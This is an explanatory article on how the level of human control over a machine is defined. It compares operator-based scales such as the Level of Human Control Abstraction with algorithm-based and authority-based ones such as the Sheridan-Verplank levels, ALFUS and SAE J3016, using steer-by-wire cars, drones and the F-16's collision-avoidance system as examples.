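# What Defines the Level of Human Control over a Machine: the Operator's Perceived Inputs or the Sophistication of the Algorithm

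## What can "the level of human control" mean?

The level of human control over a machine is how far a person, rather than the machine's software, determines what the machine does. The question arises mainly where a computer stands between the person and the moving parts, as in an airliner whose computers move the control surfaces, a car that holds its own speed, or a drone that flies to a point on a map. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers all speak of levels of control in such cases, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some base the level on the operator, the person whose job is to direct the machine while it runs, while others base it on the machine and count a person as having less control the more capable the program is.

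The word "control" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In ordinary speech, people have control when they can make events go the way they want. In engineering, control is something a machine can do with nobody present. Åström and Murray (2006), in a draft textbook on feedback, define it as "the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems", and a thermostat in an empty house meets that definition. An engineer can therefore improve the control of a machine without giving anybody more control over it.

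### The control loop

In a car with steer-by-wire, a computer turns the front wheels, and no shaft joins them to the steering wheel. Suppose the driver sees the car drifting towards the edge of the lane and turns the steering wheel. That turn is a control input, which is anything the operator does that the machine treats as a command, from moving a stick to naming a destination. A sensor measures the turn, and the computer calculates an angle for the front wheels using its control algorithm, the rule that converts inputs and sensor readings into movements. An electric motor, the actuator, pushes the wheels towards that angle. Another sensor measures the wheels' actual angle, and the computer corrects the motor if this differs from the target.

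Returning the result to the calculation in this way is called feedback, and it closes the loop. Ruts in the road and gusts of wind keep pushing the car off course, and engineers call these pushes disturbances. Feedback lets the computer counter a disturbance that nobody predicted, because the correction depends only on the resulting error. But Åström and Murray point out that a badly designed loop can cause oscillations or runaway behavior, and that sensor errors can affect the machine's movements.

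The driver also closes a loop. *Introduction to Control Systems*, a textbook chapter, uses a person steering a car with open eyes as its example of a closed loop and an electric toaster as its example of an open one. A driver who shuts their eyes can still turn the wheel, but the inputs no longer depend on where the car is.

So the by-wire car has a fast loop, run by the computer, inside a slower one that runs through the driver. Designers nest loops this way on purpose. *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation for the drone autopilot software PX4, shows the arrangement for a fixed-wing aircraft. The outer loop subtracts the aircraft's estimated attitude (how far it banks and pitches) from the attitude it should have, and multiplies the difference by a constant to get a target rate of rotation. If the aircraft should bank at 20 degrees, is at 10, and the constant is 3 per second, the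 target is 30 degrees per second. The inner loop compares that target with the measured rate and calculates the angular acceleration needed to close the gap. The software then converts that acceleration into positions for the ailerons, elevators and rudder.

An inner loop has to respond faster than the loop that sets its target, or new targets arrive before the machine has met the old ones. Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips* mentions an unofficial rule that the inner loop should be four times faster. According to Bitcraze, which makes the small Crazyflie drone, the drone's loops for attitude and rate of rotation each run 500 times a second, inside a loop for position and velocity. A person could not do the work of those inner loops by hand at that speed.

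Driving has similar layers. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes a strategic level (planning to stop and turn at an upcoming intersection), a tactical level (starting a lane change) and an operational level (staying in the lane). Some researchers add an execution level for the nerves and muscles that carry out the movement. An operator's input can enter at any of these layers, and on some machines the entry point changes during use. In PX4's software for multi-rotor drones, for example, some flight modes bypass the position loop, which runs only when the drone is holding its place or when the requested velocity along an axis is zero. The algorithm handles the loops inside the point where the input enters, and the operator handles those outside it.

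### One steering wheel in three cars

Suppose three drivers each turn the steering wheel by 15 degrees. In the mechanical car, a shaft and gears with a 15 to 1 ratio turn the front wheels by 1 degree. The power-steering car has the same shaft and gears, plus an electric motor that adds force. The by-wire car resembles a prototype that Klomp, Bruzelius and colleagues built at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology and describe in *Steer-by-wire* (2024). Above 100 km/h, its steering ratio is that of an ordinary car, but at standstill its computer makes the steering about five times as direct.

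| Car | What the driver specifies | What the driver feels | What 15 degrees does to the front wheels | Control algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Steering-wheel angle, moment by moment | Forces from the tyres, through the shaft | 1 degree at any speed | None |
| Power-steering | Steering-wheel angle, moment by moment | Forces from the tyres, less the motor's help | 1 degree at any speed | A rule for how much force to add |
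| By-wire | Steering-wheel angle, moment by moment | Forces that a computer calculates and a motor produces | 5 degrees at standstill, 1 degree from 100 km/h | A few formulas for angle and force |

Between standstill and 100 km/h, the by-wire car's computer multiplies the ordinary response by 1 + 4(1 − v/100)⁴, where v is the speed in km/h. At 50 km/h the factor is 1.25, so the 15 degrees turn the front wheels by 1.25 degrees. With a square in place of the fourth power, the factor would be 2. Klomp and colleagues tried both on a test track and found that the fourth power made the change during acceleration more natural.

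The entries for what the driver specifies are identical, but the same turn of the steering wheel can command different things. For an idealised car in a steady bend, a fixed steering ratio makes the steering-wheel angle a command for a curve. With 2.7 metres between the axles, 1 degree at the front wheels gives a circle of about 155 metres' radius at any speed, but the sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed, from about 1.2 m/s² at 50 km/h to about 5 m/s² at 100 km/h. The designer of a by-wire car can instead make the ratio change with the square of the speed, so that the same steering-wheel angle commands a sideways acceleration.

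Even in a car with a steering shaft, what the driver feels is partly designed. Klomp and colleagues note that in assisted steering, a vital part of the force at the wheel comes from designed control rather than physics. In their by-wire prototype, all of the force came from designed control. They fitted simple expressions to measurements from a conventional car, with one term for the steering wheel's angle and the car's speed, one for friction and one for damping. On a lap of the track, the force resembled that of the conventional system. However, their formulas left out the grip between tyre and road, so a driver could not have felt through the wheel that the surface had become slippery.

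The fivefold response at standstill doesn't give the driver five times as much control, since the driver of the mechanical car gets the same 5 degrees at the front wheels by turning the steering wheel 75 degrees. The range of wheel angles a driver can reach matters more. One proposal for by-wire cars stops the steering wheel at 150 degrees to either side so that drivers never shift their grip. At a ratio of 15 to 1, they could then turn the front wheels by only 10 degrees at high speed. Klomp and colleagues therefore also tried a formula that restores the full range by turning the front wheels more per degree of steering as the steering wheel nears its stop. They write that an inexperienced driver might not notice which of the two formulas the car was using. But in a violent swerve at high speed, the formula that restores the full range could turn the front wheels much further than the driver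 intended.

### Five quantities that can come apart

Input detail is how finely the operator must specify what the machine does. It is the same in all three cars but would drop sharply if the driver only named a destination. Felt control is the operator's experience of causing and directing what happens, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Actual influence is how far the outcome would change if the operator's input changed. Authority is the power to decide or override, whether a person or a machine holds it. Sophistication is how complex or capable the control algorithm is.

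The by-wire car above 100 km/h shows that the sophistication of the software and the driver's influence are different things. Software carries out every movement of the front wheels, but turning the steering wheel near the centre has the same effect as in the mechanical car.

Blending separates several more of these meanings. In shared control, a person and an algorithm act on the same movement at the same time, sometimes by having their steering commands mixed into one. Suppose a computer gives the driver's command a weight of one fifth and its own command four fifths. The driver's 15 degrees now shift the front wheels by 0.2 degrees instead of 1. The driver's input is as detailed as before. The driver may also feel almost as much in control, since Abbink and colleagues warn that this kind of mixing hides the controller's activity unless the designer adds feedback. They hold that it also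 gives the machine final steering authority, which becomes a problem when the driver wants to overrule it. The mixing rule is a line of arithmetic, although the program that calculates the computer's command may be elaborate.

A person can also have authority over a machine without giving it any input. The prototype of Klomp and colleagues had two steering wheels. The test driver on the right used the experimental by-wire system, while a co-driver on the left sat at the car's original wheel. Any force on the original wheel immediately cut off the by-wire system. On an uneventful lap, the test driver determined the car's entire path, while the co-driver did nothing but could have ended the experiment at any moment.

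### Three readings of "the operator's perception of control inputs"

People who define human control from the operator's side sometimes say it depends on how the operator perceives the control inputs. This phrase can refer to the inputs the machine requires, such as a steering angle, a speed, or a destination. It can also refer to what the operator believes those inputs do, or to the operator's feeling of being in control while giving them.

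Required inputs are part of the machine's interface, so an observer can read them off the controls or the manual without asking the operator. Beliefs and feelings belong to the operator, and two drivers of the same car may differ in both. A newcomer to the by-wire car may feel fully in control while believing that 15 degrees at the steering wheel always turn the front wheels equally far, which is false below 100 km/h. Even a driver who knows the formula might turn the wheel too far, because a varying steering ratio can demand a long period of motor adaptation, according to Abbink and colleagues.

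Feeling and belief also affect each other and the operator's inputs. *Prediction of the Subjective Impression of Passenger Car Roll Dynamics on the Driver* (2020) describes tests in which drivers judged how a car's body leaned under different amounts of steering assistance. With more assistance, they needed less force to steer, so they tended to turn the wheel further, which made the car lean more. The drivers attributed the extra lean to a less well supported body and rated the car worse.

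### Two definitions and what a level is for

The level of human control can be defined by the operator's inputs or experience (an operator-based definition) or by the sophistication of the control algorithm (an algorithm-based definition).

In *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2020) draw a similar line between "operator-centric" and "technology-centric" scales. Their own five-level scale, the Level of Human Control Abstraction, is operator-centric and uses the required-inputs reading, classifying a system's state by the inputs its operator must give. They call the older levels of automation technology-centric because those rank how much of a task or decision the machine takes over. A definition based on the operator's beliefs or feelings would also be operator-based, but it could put the same car at a different level.

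The better definition may depend on what the level is used for. A designer may want to know how much attention a machine will require. *A Framework for Analyzing and Discussing Level of Human Control Abstraction* (Johnson, 2017), a master's thesis that preceded the journal article, starts from this need because existing levels of autonomy sort systems by who holds control authority, which does not necessarily determine the operator's workload. Drivers of the three cars must all watch the road continuously, however much physical effort each car saves them.

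After a crash, the level of human control matters because it bears on responsibility. An investigator of the by-wire car would want to know what the driver could still have changed, who or what could have overridden the driver, and what the driver had reason to believe about the steering. The automation researchers Inagaki and Sheridan tie authority to responsibility, and partly for that reason they dispute the common principle that the human must always have final authority. They argue that human abilities are limited, so whether the principle is right depends on the context.

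Regulators must sort machines before the public uses them, so they need properties that an inspector can check. An inspector can see from the driver's seat which inputs a car requires, but would need access to the software, or a test track long enough to turn the wheel hard at well over 100 km/h, to find out which of the two by-wire steering formulas the car contains.

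## How does a scale based on the operator's inputs work?

The Level of Human Control Abstraction (LHCA) is a five-level scale on which higher levels require less detail from the operator. At level 1 the operator positions each moving part of the machine, while at level 5 the operator describes a mission before the machine sets off and might do nothing more. "Abstraction" refers to the distance between what the operator specifies and what the parts do, which grows with each level.

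Johnson proposed the scale in a 2017 thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2017) presented it at an engineering conference in *A framework for understanding automation in terms of levels of human control*, and their 2020 article applied it to existing vehicles.

The thesis separates the states of a system by the control and monitoring tasks that people perform and the level of the decisions they make. In both the thesis and the 2020 article, a level does not depend on what operators feel or believe, so two pilots who fly the same aircraft in the same mode are at the same level even if one has misunderstood what the mode does.

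### One drone at five levels

A later thesis from the same institute (Andrews, 2020, *Human Performance Modeling*) briefly defines the five levels. The table combines these definitions with the mental tasks that Johnson and colleagues assign to the operator of a fixed-wing drone.

| Level | What the operator specifies | Tasks that pass to the machine at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct | Positions of the control surfaces, and motor power | None |
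| 2. Augmented | Movements, such as a rate of roll | Setting the control surfaces and motor power |
| 3. Parametric | Values to hold, such as an altitude | Choosing pitch, roll, yaw and thrust |
| 4. Goal-oriented | A goal during the flight, such as landing at a certain place | Choosing altitude and speed, planning the path, avoiding obstacles |
| 5. Mission-capable | A whole mission, before take-off | Choosing the intermediate goals |

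At level 1 the operator holds two joysticks, and each joystick axis moves one control surface or sets the power of the motor. The operator does all the mental work, from deciding where to go next to working out how far to deflect the rudder in a crosswind. A short lapse of attention can be dangerous, because nothing else will correct the drone. A delay on the radio link can make this level unsafe even for an attentive operator.

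At level 2, the operator still uses joysticks, but each axis now commands thrust or a rate of roll, pitch or yaw. An algorithm converts the command into positions for the control surfaces. In the PX4 autopilot, which uses nested control loops, this command would be the target for the inner loop. A centred stick commands a roll rate of zero, so if a gust starts to roll the drone, the algorithm moves the ailerons to counter it without waiting for the operator to react. Johnson and colleagues expect brief lapses by the operator to cause a loss of control less often than at level 1.

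At level 3 the operator might set an altitude of 300 metres and a heading of due north, and the autopilot holds both until the operator changes one. Between changes the operator can attend to other things. But the autopilot doesn't avoid obstacles such as radio masts, so somebody still has to watch for them and for faults in the drone itself. The risk grows with the time between checks.

The operator of a level 4 drone picks a goal from a pre-programmed set, such as flying to a given place and landing there. The machine sets the altitude, speed and path, and avoids obstacles. Johnson and colleagues think the operator could do other work for long periods while waiting for alerts. Safety depends mostly on the automation, including whether an alert comes early enough for the operator to understand what has gone wrong. At level 5 the machine also sets its intermediate goals, and the operator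 may never touch the controls after take-off.

The machine takes over three tasks between levels 3 and 4, but only one at each of the other steps. The step to level 4 also frees the operator from watching the surroundings, so it should make by far the largest difference to how much attention the operator must give the drone.

In return, the operator gives up fine control and knowledge of what the machine is doing. Johnson and colleagues add that the operator also loses what they call operational flexibility, the freedom to use a machine in ways its designers did not plan. A skilled operator who commands each control surface can invent a manoeuvre, while a level 5 machine may be able to perform only the missions it was built for.

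### The rules for sorting a machine

Johnson and colleagues first classify a system by whether the operator gives continuous inputs, such as constant small movements of a stick, or only discrete ones, such as typing in an altitude. A system with continuous inputs is at level 1 if those inputs determine the exact positions of the control surfaces and the engine settings, and at level 2 if an algorithm ultimately determines them.

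For a system with only discrete inputs, the level then depends on whether the operator or the machine carries most of the responsibility for monitoring safety and avoiding obstacles. If the operator does, the system is at level 3. If the machine does, the system is at level 4 when the operator sets goals during the mission and level 5 when the operator sets them only beforehand.

The scale assigns a level to a machine's current state, so the level can change. A pilot who switches on the autopilot moves the aircraft from level 1 or 2 to level 3, and moves it back by switching the autopilot off. The machine can also change levels by itself.

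In many vehicles, software may handle some controls but not others. Ordinary cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen, which looks like level 3, but the driver still steers, which is level 1. Johnson and colleagues classify such cases by the operator's most detailed input, so a driver using cruise control stays at level 1. They do this because the most detailed input largely determines how attentive the driver must be. Someone who must steer has to watch the road all the time, even when software controls the speed.

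Setting the level by the most detailed input is a sensible way to estimate attention, but it ignores every other input. Cruise control takes over the continuous adjustment of speed without changing the level. A car whose software also managed braking and the distance from the car in front would still be at level 1 as long as the driver steered. Measuring how much of the car's behaviour the driver determines would require a separate level for each control.

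### Aircraft, drones and two ground vehicles

Johnson and colleagues applied the scale to several crewed aircraft and drones, including the F-16 fighter and the DJI Phantom, a small multi-rotor drone. They added one commercial car system and one unmanned ground vehicle to see whether the scale would work outside aviation. They found examples of all five levels. Some machines could run at only one level, while others let the operator choose among several.

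Most of the systems operated at level 3 or below. Vehicles with people on board went no higher than level 3, which Johnson and colleagues attributed to immature technology, liability and regulation. Only drones went higher, and one of them operated only at level 5. Its manufacturer had designed it for people with minimal training to fly close to obstacles, where the drone must react faster than a person can. A lower level would have required more detailed human input and very probably caused a crash.

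Johnson and colleagues similarly advise against flying an unstable machine such as a multi-rotor drone at level 1, because it needs continuous adjustment of several controls that affect one another, often more than a person can manage. They accept that the sensors behind level 2 can fail, as happened in the 2008 loss of a B-2 bomber, but argue that in a well-designed system such a failure is less of a risk than a pilot trying to steady an unstable aircraft by hand.

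The most significant finding, according to the paper, is that some fly-by-wire aircraft are at level 1 and others at level 2, so the presence of a computer in the control path doesn't by itself determine the level. In these aircraft, electrical signals replace the mechanical connection between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. In the simpler kind, the signal only transmits the stick's position and the surface moves to match, so the pilot still decides exactly where the surface is. In an augmented aircraft, the stick is one of several inputs to an algorithm that also uses sensor readings, and the pilot no longer decides the surface's position.

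The by-wire car in the previous section shows how fine this distinction can be. Johnson and colleagues did not classify it, but a strict reading of their test would put it at level 2 below 100 km/h, where the steering ratio varies, and at level 1 above that speed, where the ratio is fixed. A driver accelerating past 100 km/h would change level only because of a one-line formula, while making the same kind of movements and watching the road just as closely.

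### The F-16 and an unconscious pilot

The hardest case for the scale is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), a safety system on the F-16. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, have lost track of their situation or have fainted under high acceleration. Auto-GCAS calculates when a crash is imminent and gives audible and visual warnings. If the pilot does not respond, it levels the wings, brings the aircraft to a safe altitude and keeps it there, on a heading based on the aircraft's last course.

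Before the warning, with the autopilot off, the pilot gives continuous inputs, but nobody does once Auto-GCAS acts. Johnson and colleagues reason that the recovery follows predetermined values, since the flight manual states the safe altitude and cruising speed, and they count these values as discrete inputs. That rules out levels 1 and 2. The remaining question is who avoids obstacles.

Auto-GCAS relies on a stored map of the terrain and cannot detect other aircraft. Johnson and colleagues therefore leave the pilot responsible for avoiding everything that is not on the map. They say that in this case a pilot can have that responsibility even while unconscious, so they rate the aircraft at level 3. They say its designers and operators accept the risk of a mid-air collision, which is smaller than that of a nearly certain crash into the ground.

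The rating follows from the rules, but the rules fit this case poorly. An unconscious pilot supplies no inputs and has no actual influence on the aircraft's path. Engineers chose the altitude and speed long before the flight, and the pilot's only contribution is not responding to the warnings.

"Responsible" also has two meanings here. It can mean that somebody has the task of looking out for other aircraft, or that somebody is answerable if the aircraft hits one. An unconscious pilot cannot look out for anything, so nobody performs the task during the recovery. The aircraft is at level 3 because its software cannot detect and avoid other traffic. If engineers gave Auto-GCAS that ability, the rule about obstacles would place the same recovery above level 3, although the pilot would be just as unconscious. A scale based on the operator's inputs therefore depends here on what the algorithm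 can do.

Johnson and colleagues could reply that a level describes what the operator needs to do when the machine is in a given state, whether or not the operator can do it. In that case, a designer can learn from the level 3 rating of an F-16 in recovery that somebody needs to check for traffic from time to time, even though the only person on board may be unable to. But the rating doesn't mean that the pilot has as much control as one who has just set an autopilot and is looking out of the window.

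### A reviewer's demand for risk analysis

The journal *Systems* published the reviews of the 2020 article with the authors' replies. One reviewer recommended publication with minor corrections. The other wanted a fundamental redesign, with risk analysis governing every decision within the framework. This reviewer also objected that the scale could not be validated in an individual case without quantified and calibrated data, and was therefore unsafe as a basis for decisions.

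Johnson and colleagues declined to redesign the scale. They answered that the earlier frameworks they had discussed do not address risk either, and that engineers often use qualitative measures for problems that are hard to define or measure. They did add a description of the risks at each level.

They also replied that "there is not a monotonic relationship between risk and LHCA", meaning that risk neither rises nor falls steadily as the level goes up, and gave three examples. In an unstable aircraft such as a flying wing or a helicopter, giving the innermost control loop to the machine usually reduces risk. When the automation is not fully reliable and the operator is alert and well trained, more human control probably reduces risk. When the operator is untrained, tired or overloaded, giving the machine more control may be safer, even if it is not fully reliable. A risk analysis would therefore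 have to compare the abilities of the person and the machine at each level and keep updating the comparison during use.

In the second round, the reviewer repeated the demand. Johnson and colleagues conceded that engineers have methods for estimating the reliability of people within a system, and that these might extend to the scale. But they said the result would depend heavily on the operator's expertise, alertness, workload and distraction, all of which are hard to quantify.

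The omission of risk from earlier frameworks is a weak reason to leave it out of a new one. A much stronger reason is that the same change of level can lower or raise risk, as the F-16 shows. Moving to level 3 a few seconds before a crash makes the flight far safer if the pilot is unconscious, but could spoil a controlled manoeuvre if the pilot is awake and following a valley on purpose. The level is the same in both cases, so a regulator could not use it as a safety rating. The reviewer's complaint about validation also has some merit, because the article infers the link between levels and attention from an analysis of tasks and does not measure it.

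### Andrews's simulated fighter pilot

Andrews looked for that link in a computer model, in a thesis that Rusnock and Miller, two of the scale's creators, helped supervise. The model represents a fighter pilot who flies one aircraft and commands three armed drones by voice against four enemy aircraft.

No people took part in the simulation. Andrews based it on an earlier Air Force experiment and checked the first version of the model against the results. In that experiment, nine former military pilots each flew four such engagements in a simulated cockpit. The model divides a mission into tasks, such as scanning the sky or giving an order. Each task has a duration and scores for the demands it makes on sight, hearing, thought, speech and other channels. A detailed steering order, for example, scores 4.3 for hearing, 5.3 for thought and 2.0 for speech, or 11.6 in all. The software adds up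 the scores of all tasks in progress at each moment, and Andrews treats a total of 60 as the point where the pilot has more to do than anyone can do well.

Andrews compared three kinds of order that a pilot can give to drones. In vector steering, the pilot tells a drone, for example, to turn left by 45 degrees or to fly at 180 knots. In pilot-directed engagement, the pilot gives a broader order, such as to intercept a certain target, and the drones work out how to fly there in formation. With the tactical battle manager, the pilot orders an attack, and the drones plan it and carry it out unless the pilot intervenes. Andrews places vector steering at level 3 and the other two at level 4. The model also had a version with no drones and a version in which the pilot used all three kinds of order but stayed out of the fighting.

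| Version of the model | LHCA level of the drones | Average workload | Enemies surviving, of 4 | Drones surviving, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drones | None | 33.83 | 3.78 | None used |
| Vector steering | 3 | 43.22 | 2.47 | 2.86 |
| Pilot-directed engagement | 4 | 42.73 | 1.78 | 2.88 |
| Tactical battle manager | 4 | 42.15 | 1.42 | 2.92 |
| All three kinds of order, pilot not fighting | 3 and 4 | 19.77 | 1.95 | 2.91 |

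The survival figures are averages over 1,000 runs of each version, and the workload figures come from 30 runs. The simulated team destroyed more of the enemy with broader orders. The tactical battle manager eliminated all four enemy aircraft in 22 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for vector steering. Andrews notes that this was expected if the automation directs the drones nearly as well as the pilot does, as the simulation assumes. If real automation were worse, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

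Workload fell as the orders became broader, as the scale would predict, but only from 43.22 to 42.15, or about 2.5 percent. The model's inputs also made a decrease almost certain. Andrews assumed that commanding a drone takes 40 seconds with vector steering, 10 with pilot-directed engagement and 5 with the tactical battle manager, reasoning that a pilot needs many small orders to get the same result as one broad order. Andrews also gave the broader orders slightly lower scores.

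Those assumptions made little difference in the model. Cutting the time for an order to an eighth barely changed the average, perhaps because the pilot still had to supervise the drones, a task with the same score for thought under all three kinds of order. The pilot also had to fly a fighter. If the rule about the most detailed input applied to the pilot's whole job and not just to the drones, the level would be 1 or 2 in every version of the model, since the pilot always has a hand on the fighter's controls. The scale would then predict roughly what the simulation produced.

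Workload fell sharply, to 19.77, in the version of the model where the pilot used mixed orders and did not fight. Andrews concludes that drones should accept a mixture of all three kinds of order, and argues that the pilot could still anticipate what the drones will do. But the fall may have come entirely from removing the pilot's own attacks on the enemy. In an earlier version, where the pilot used mixed orders and did fight, the average was 42.34, close to the figures for each kind of order alone. Workload in that version went above 60 twice, both times when radio messages arrived during other tasks. The drones' LHCA level can't be used to predict such moments, because the radio has nothing to do with how the pilot commands the drones.

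Andrews's main criticism of the scale is that it lacks precision. An order to intercept a target and an order to attack it are both at level 4, although the pilot has less to perceive and think about after ordering the attack. The simulation results support this criticism. Workload fell by 0.49 points from vector steering to pilot-directed engagement, which are on different levels, and by 0.58 points from pilot-directed engagement to the tactical battle manager, which are on the same level. Andrews suggests that designers' real choices may often be within a level rather than between levels.

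The drones also fitted level 4 badly. At that level the machine should take over monitoring safety and avoiding obstacles, yet Andrews's pilot still had to watch the drones and step in to save them from enemy fire. Under the rule about obstacles, they arguably belonged at level 3. Andrews proposes combining the scale with a second method, interdependence analysis, which tracks whether the person or the machine performs each small part of a task and how they support each other. Johnson and colleagues say it is unclear whether their five levels are the right ones. They care more that designers weigh fine control against the attention it requires, and they expect the levels would need rethinking for anything other than vehicles and similar physical devices.

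## Does a more sophisticated algorithm mean less human control?

Under an algorithm-based definition, a more sophisticated control algorithm means the operator has less control. The argument for this definition is based on what a person can predict, check and correct.

To direct a machine, an operator has to know roughly what an input will do. Drivers can learn this quickly in a car with mechanical steering, because turning the steering wheel 15 degrees always turns the front wheels 1 degree. If software also takes account of the car's speed, the grip of the road, a camera and a map, the same 15 degrees can have many different results, depending on readings the driver never sees. Drivers who can't predict the result of an input have less control over what the car does.

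Checking the software also quickly becomes harder. A program with 10 on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, while one with 30 has more than a billion. An engineer who tried one combination a second would need 17 minutes for the first program and 34 years for the second.

A machine is easiest to correct when people have written its rules by hand. An engineer can then find the formula that makes the steering feel wrong and change it, much as Klomp and colleagues tried a fourth power in place of a square. A neural network that has learned to steer from examples contains no such formula. Engineers can retrain it, but that may also change how the car behaves in situations it already handled well.

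A more complex algorithm can reduce human control, but it can also increase it. The software that steadies a multi-rotor drone, for example, makes the machine more complex but also easier to direct. An operator needs to predict how the machine will respond to inputs, and this can become easier as the program becomes more complicated. An inspector who must approve the program has the harder job of understanding how it produces those responses.

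### Ways to measure sophistication

"Sophistication" could refer to the number of inputs and modes an algorithm has, the difficulty of the tasks it handles, or whether it learned its rules. These measures can rank the same machines differently. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a common vocabulary for the complexity of machines, in which "automatic" machines respond to their surroundings in simple, mechanical ways and "automated" machines follow more complex rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could directly predict by inspecting the code.

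Scharre and Horowitz classify self-driving cars as automated and a learning thermostat as autonomous, so the thermostat ranks higher even though the car has far more sensors and a much harder task. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the categories are unclear and that people may disagree about where a system belongs. A regulator who adopted an algorithm-based definition would have to choose a measure of sophistication, and that choice would determine whether the thermostat's owner or the car's passenger counted as having less control.

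### Authority over a decision

The best-known levels of automation rank how much of the deciding and acting is left to the computer, not how sophisticated its algorithm is. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed ten levels in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in 2000, roughly as follows.

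| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person makes every decision and acts on it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
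| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The levels mainly rank how much authority the computer has. At level 5, nothing happens if the operator leaves the room, because nobody has approved the action. At level 6, the computer acts as soon as the time for a veto runs out. Between levels 7 and 9, only the information the person receives changes. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) observe in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* that the automation communicates less as it becomes more autonomous, until the person faces a silent black box.

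None of the ten levels depends on how the computer reaches its decision. A program that tossed a coin and acted on the result, ignoring what anyone wanted, would be at level 10, while a chess program stronger than any human player would be at level 4 if it only suggested a move.

Sophistication can still affect how people use their authority. A player who can't follow a chess program's reasoning has little basis for rejecting its moves and may accept all of them. The player could still refuse any move, but in practice the program would be choosing every one. This is the strongest argument for defining control by the algorithm, because a scale of formal authority would give this player the same score as one who evaluates each move.

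Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also replaced the single scale with a four-stage model, in which acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out can each have their own level of automation. In a car with a night-vision camera that picks out pedestrians, software does much of the acquiring and analysing, but the driver decides whether to brake and presses the pedal. Recognising a pedestrian in the dark takes a far more sophisticated algorithm than ordinary cruise control, but only the cruise control controls the car's speed.

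### The washing machine and the ant

Other engineers have deliberately included complexity in the scale. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) present the results of a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They point out that a washing machine needs no human interaction during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous for that reason alone. ALFUS therefore describes a machine on three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity.

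Measures of human independence include the share of mission time operators spend intervening and the level at which they intervene, from assigning a mission down to moving a servo. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and how well the machine can change its plan. Huang and colleagues propose measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would serve the mission. If a robot can move in eight directions across a flat field and all eight are acceptable, the result is 1. If only two avoid rubble, the result is 4, and if none do, it is infinite.

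That ratio doesn't measure how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. Huang and colleagues therefore add a level of difficulty, under which a bridge only 5 percent wider than the vehicle counts as highly restrictive.

They allow for a weighted average of the three axes but call it probably too simple, and a made-up example supports this. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 10 and has equal weight. A washing machine might score 10 for human independence and 1 for each kind of complexity, averaging 4. A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers through a damaged building might score 0 for independence and 6 for each kind of complexity, also averaging 4. The robot's operator directs every movement and the washing machine's owner directs none, so the average is useless as a measure of human control.

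Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even the separate axes overlap, writing that a machine is more independent of people the more it can sense, analyse, plan and decide. Independence then depends partly on ability, whereas the share of time that operators spend intervening depends on how people use the machine. A very capable drone that had to ask permission for every turn would rate as independent by its abilities but dependent by the time its operator spent intervening.

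Huang and colleagues also ask whether an ant and an unmanned vehicle have the same level of autonomy when both act entirely on their own. They suggest that the two might have the same numerical level even though their contexts are totally different. The shared number is informative about human control, since nobody is directing either of them.

### Who does the driving

Carmakers and regulators commonly use the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. The levels depend on how the driver and the system divide the work of driving.

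| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks or a fault is evident |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a typical driver could drive | System | System |

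The April 2021 edition is the current one. SAE wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and work on a successor to the ISO/SAE version began in August 2023.

SAE International states that its level numbers imply no ranking by "relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment". It gives the example of driverless shuttles on closed courses, such as those at airports, which have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep other traffic out and make the task technically easier. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more capable technology, even though a person must be ready to take over.

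A Level 0 car can also contain elaborate software. Stability control and automatic emergency braking do not raise a car's level, because they intervene only briefly and do not change the driver's role. A Level 0 car with both may have more complex software than a Level 1 car whose only aid is adaptive cruise control.

The top two levels of the scale, 4 and 5, differ mainly in technical capability. A Level 4 system works only in certain places or conditions, while a Level 5 system must cope wherever a typically skilled person could drive. On a motorway that suits both systems, a passenger has no driving duties in either car. SAE International acknowledges that it combined the division of roles and the range of conditions into one set of levels for simplicity.

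The levels describe the roles a manufacturer intends, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a level. Under J3016, a user of a Level 3 system who falls asleep in the driver's seat still counts as the person ready to take over. The LHCA treats the unconscious F-16 pilot much the same way.

The table above doesn't show how the user's authority to disengage the system changes. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the user asks. Systems at Levels 4 and 5 may delay disengaging, for example in a tight curve, or in a fast convoy where the gaps are too small for a person to drive safely. The passenger can still choose the destination. SAE International strongly discourages the phrase "the driver has control", partly because its opposite may wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority.

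### Four machines

Scharre and Horowitz argue against tying human control to complexity. They think people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it makes. The relationship ranges from a machine that stops and waits for human input, to one that acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, to one where nobody can intervene.

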